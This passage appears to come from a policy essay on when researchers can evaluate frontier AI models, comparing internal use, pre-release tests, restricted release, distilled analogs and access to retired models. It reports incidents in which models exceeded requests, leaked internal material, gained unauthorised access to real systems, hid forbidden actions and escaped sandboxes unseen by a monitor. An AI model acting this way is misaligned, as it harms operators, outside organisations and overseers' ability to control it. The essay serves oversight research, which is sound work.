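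METR wanted developers to test models for dangerous abilities before using them widely inside the company, if not earlier. It also called for better security and monitoring, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and published policies on how companies decide what to build and use. It still considered pre-release tests necessary because they can prevent many harms by outside users.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) gave three reasons why testing the final version is not enough. First, some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, for example if a model tries to corrupt its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company's monitors cover everything the model does. Third, models may recognise when they are being tested.

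The first two reasons are strong because even a perfect test of the finished model would not address them. Evaluation awareness is a weaker reason for testing earlier, since a model can recognise an early test too, but it is a better reason for giving outsiders records of the model's real work. Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it does embedded evaluations, but Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview supports it.

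Anthropic reviewed the model's behaviour for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, the first time it had arranged such a review. Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents during internal use. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down all similar jobs that other staff were running. In another, it posted internal material on a public web page against the user's intent. Anthropic says it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them. Its automated audits had not made the risk clear, because they are poor at imitating long working sessions on networked computers.

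Internal use also helped Anthropic find problems before it gave the model to partners. The company changed the model's training in response, and nearly all the incidents involved earlier versions than the one partners received. But staff mostly use a model for their own work, so researchers can't tell from staff logs what will happen when teenagers use it.

Tests can cause harm themselves. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four hacking tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. One incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first search missed it, and the company found it only in August, while collecting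 transcripts to share with METR. It might have stayed hidden longer if no outsider had been due to see the records.

Internal records also omit whatever monitoring misses, which may be a lot. AISI let a pre-release Mythos 5.2, with its safeguards off, try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched its actions but not its reasoning. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts the model carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs.

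### Counting rare failures after release

Some serious failures are very rare. Anthropic's monitoring found clear cases of early versions of Mythos Preview covering up a forbidden action in fewer than one in a million Claude Code transcripts. A test with a few thousand prompts would almost certainly miss a failure that rare.

Take a more common failure, one that occurs once in 100,000 chats. The chance of seeing it at least once in n chats is

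1 − (1 − 1/100,000)ⁿ

A tester who runs 10,000 prompts has about a 10% chance of seeing the failure at least once. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 300,000 prompts. A random sample of a million real chats should contain about ten cases, and usually between 4 and 17.

The calculation assumes that each prompt or chat has the same independent chance of failure. This is doubtful for test prompts, which may not resemble real chats, and the model may respond differently to prompts that look like tests. Real failures can also cluster, for instance if one person has the same bad conversation many times, which makes the number in a sample vary more. Somebody also has to recognise the failures, and if a filter catches only half of them, researchers will find about five.

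When researchers wait for real chats, they can count failures only after the harm has happened. If the million chats were one in every thousand that the company handled, about 10,000 failures would have occurred across all its chats by the time researchers counted ten in their sample.

Targeted testing can find rare failures with far fewer conversations than random sampling when researchers know which situation to test. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice only when a user mentions an eating disorder late in a long conversation. If one chat in 10,000 is like this and the model fails in a tenth of them, it fails in one chat in 100,000 overall. A tester who writes 100 such conversations should see about ten failures, without putting any user at risk. But the tester has to think of the situation first, and the test can't show how common such conversations are. Logs can help with both problems.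 Researchers could look for new kinds of failure in one model's logs, then test the next model for them before its release.

Targeted searches also work on records that already exist. After finding its fourth hacking incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and other internal sources. It first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts that this step flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A random sample of a million transcripts would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the four. However, the search could find only the kind of problem it was designed for.

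### A restricted first release

A developer can also release a model to a small group first. For Mythos Preview, the group included Apple, Google, Microsoft and other launch partners, as well as over 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the programme, according to its *Project Glasswing* page. Meanwhile, it planned to develop safeguards and test them on a less dangerous model. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not one of the trusted partners, thought the security risks were credible and the delay was a reasonable trade-off.

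Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards against hacking and dangerous biology, on 9 June, only nine weeks after the announcement (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026).

Outsiders learned a good deal in those nine weeks, but not everything they wanted to know. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Two days after Fable 5's release, the research group Epoch AI published *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of all the public evidence it could find. The review combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting known flaws (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Some people had thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly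 because they had seen results for an early version that was much weaker than the one partners received.

Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than older models at finding flaws. In May, 21 organisations recorded 262% more serious flaws than the 2025 level. But companies were also spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

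If partners had reported how much computing they used to find each flaw, or had run an older model on the same code with the same budget, researchers could have separated the effect of the model's skill from the effect of spending. In future, Anthropic could make such reports a condition of free credits, with a delay so that companies can fix the flaws first.

This kind of release provides little evidence about ordinary users. None of the launch partners is a university, and the terms restricted the model to cybersecurity work. A company that wants to learn about the public could start with a small random group of its users, much as Google says it may open a new model to part of its user base first. If 100,000 people had ten chats each, the million chats should contain about ten of the rare failures described above. A one-in-a-thousand sample after a full launch would also contain about ten,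 but users would have experienced about 10,000 failures in total instead of ten. The company would have to share the logs with researchers quickly and be willing to delay the full launch if they found something serious.

### Small "analog" models

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose a different compromise. Developers would have to publish a small "analog" of each leading model within one to three months of deploying it. The analog would have 0.5% to 5% as many parameters as the large model and would be trained on the same data, then on the large model's outputs, a form of distillation. Anyone could download the analog and study its internal workings, which outsiders can't do with a closed model.

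The delay is meant to give the developer time to add safeguards to the large model and check that the analog wouldn't help people misuse it. Researchers would still get the analog early enough to influence how the developer and regulators oversee the large model. Because of the delay, the proposal can't help anyone stop a launch, although lessons from one analog might improve tests of the next large model.

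Its main assumption is that what researchers learn from a small model also holds for a much larger one. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers disabled a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour by changing the internal activity of a model with 0.5 billion parameters. When they adapted the change to models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the trigger's success rate fell from about 100% to below 5%. Another experiment transferred similar changes from models with 1 and 3 billion parameters to one with 8 billion.

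These results are encouraging, but in both experiments the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one. Under the proposal, it would be 20 to 200 times as large. Some of the behaviour that worries evaluators most, such as recognising a test or escaping from a sandbox, may also require abilities that a small model lacks.

The cost estimate of about $93,000 for an analog with 8 billion parameters looks too low if the analog has to learn from all the same data. Training usually takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, so 10 trillion tokens would take roughly 330,000 processor-hours at 400 trillion calculations a second per processor. At the paper's price of about $12 per processor-hour, this would cost around $4 million. A large developer could still afford it easily, but it would be over 4% of the training budget that the paper assumes for the large model,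 not 0.1%.

An analog would contain no records of what users did, so it would be of little use for counting harms. But it would remain available after the developer withdrew the original.

### Access after retirement

The withdrawal of old models already affects a lot of published research. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language technology from 2018 to 2026. Of these, 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 71.6% of that group relied on at least one deprecated version (marked for withdrawal or already withdrawn), and 34.3% relied on at least one that had already been withdrawn. For 1,348 papers, the providers had withdrawn all the closed models used, so nobody could repeat those experiments through an official service.

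Researchers are partly to blame, because only 14% of the mentions of closed models gave an exact version. Without that, it is hard to tell which version the researchers tested, even while the model is still running. Dong and colleagues suggest that every paper should state the exact version, how the researchers accessed it, whether its provider plans to withdraw it, what it cost, and how others could replicate the work afterwards. Researchers can do most of this, but for a closed model they can't promise replication without the developer's help.

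Storing a retired model costs much less than running it. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on one hard drive, but it needs many processors to answer prompts. A developer could save money by running the model for only one week a year, on all the prompts that researchers had submitted. The developer would also have to protect the stored copy for as long as it existed, since METR's warning about theft applies to any dangerous model that a company keeps, even one that nobody is using.

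Old records matter too, because some harms are discovered late. A request under the Digital Services Act can take more than half a year, and a company may have replaced the model by then. Even after users delete their chats, a company could keep monthly counts and metadata that no longer identify anyone. Test transcripts seldom contain users' conversations, so privacy is rarely a good reason to delete them.

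### The stages compared

The table includes the two intermediate designs. It also includes many records that companies do not currently share but that researchers could use if they had access.

| Stage | Available records | Question researchers could answer | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff's usage logs, monitoring records, incident reports | Does the model cause harm in real work, and do the company's controls catch it? | Staff use the model differently from the public, and harm can reach outsiders before they know the model exists |
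| Before release | Test transcripts and scores, logs from older models | Is the model dangerous enough to delay or change the launch? | Time is short, and the model may suspect a test |
| Restricted first release | Logs and reports from a small group | Do the test results hold up in practice? | The developer chooses the group, which may use the model for only a few purposes |
| Public use | Large-scale usage logs with metadata, complaints | How often do failures occur, and who is affected? | Users have already suffered the harm, and studying their chats puts their privacy at risk |
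| One to three months after release, with an analog | A small open model and a description of its training | How do models of this kind work inside? | The findings may not apply to the large model |
| Retirement | Stored model, test transcripts, counts and metadata | Does an earlier finding hold up? | The developer must pay to run the old model and keep it secure |
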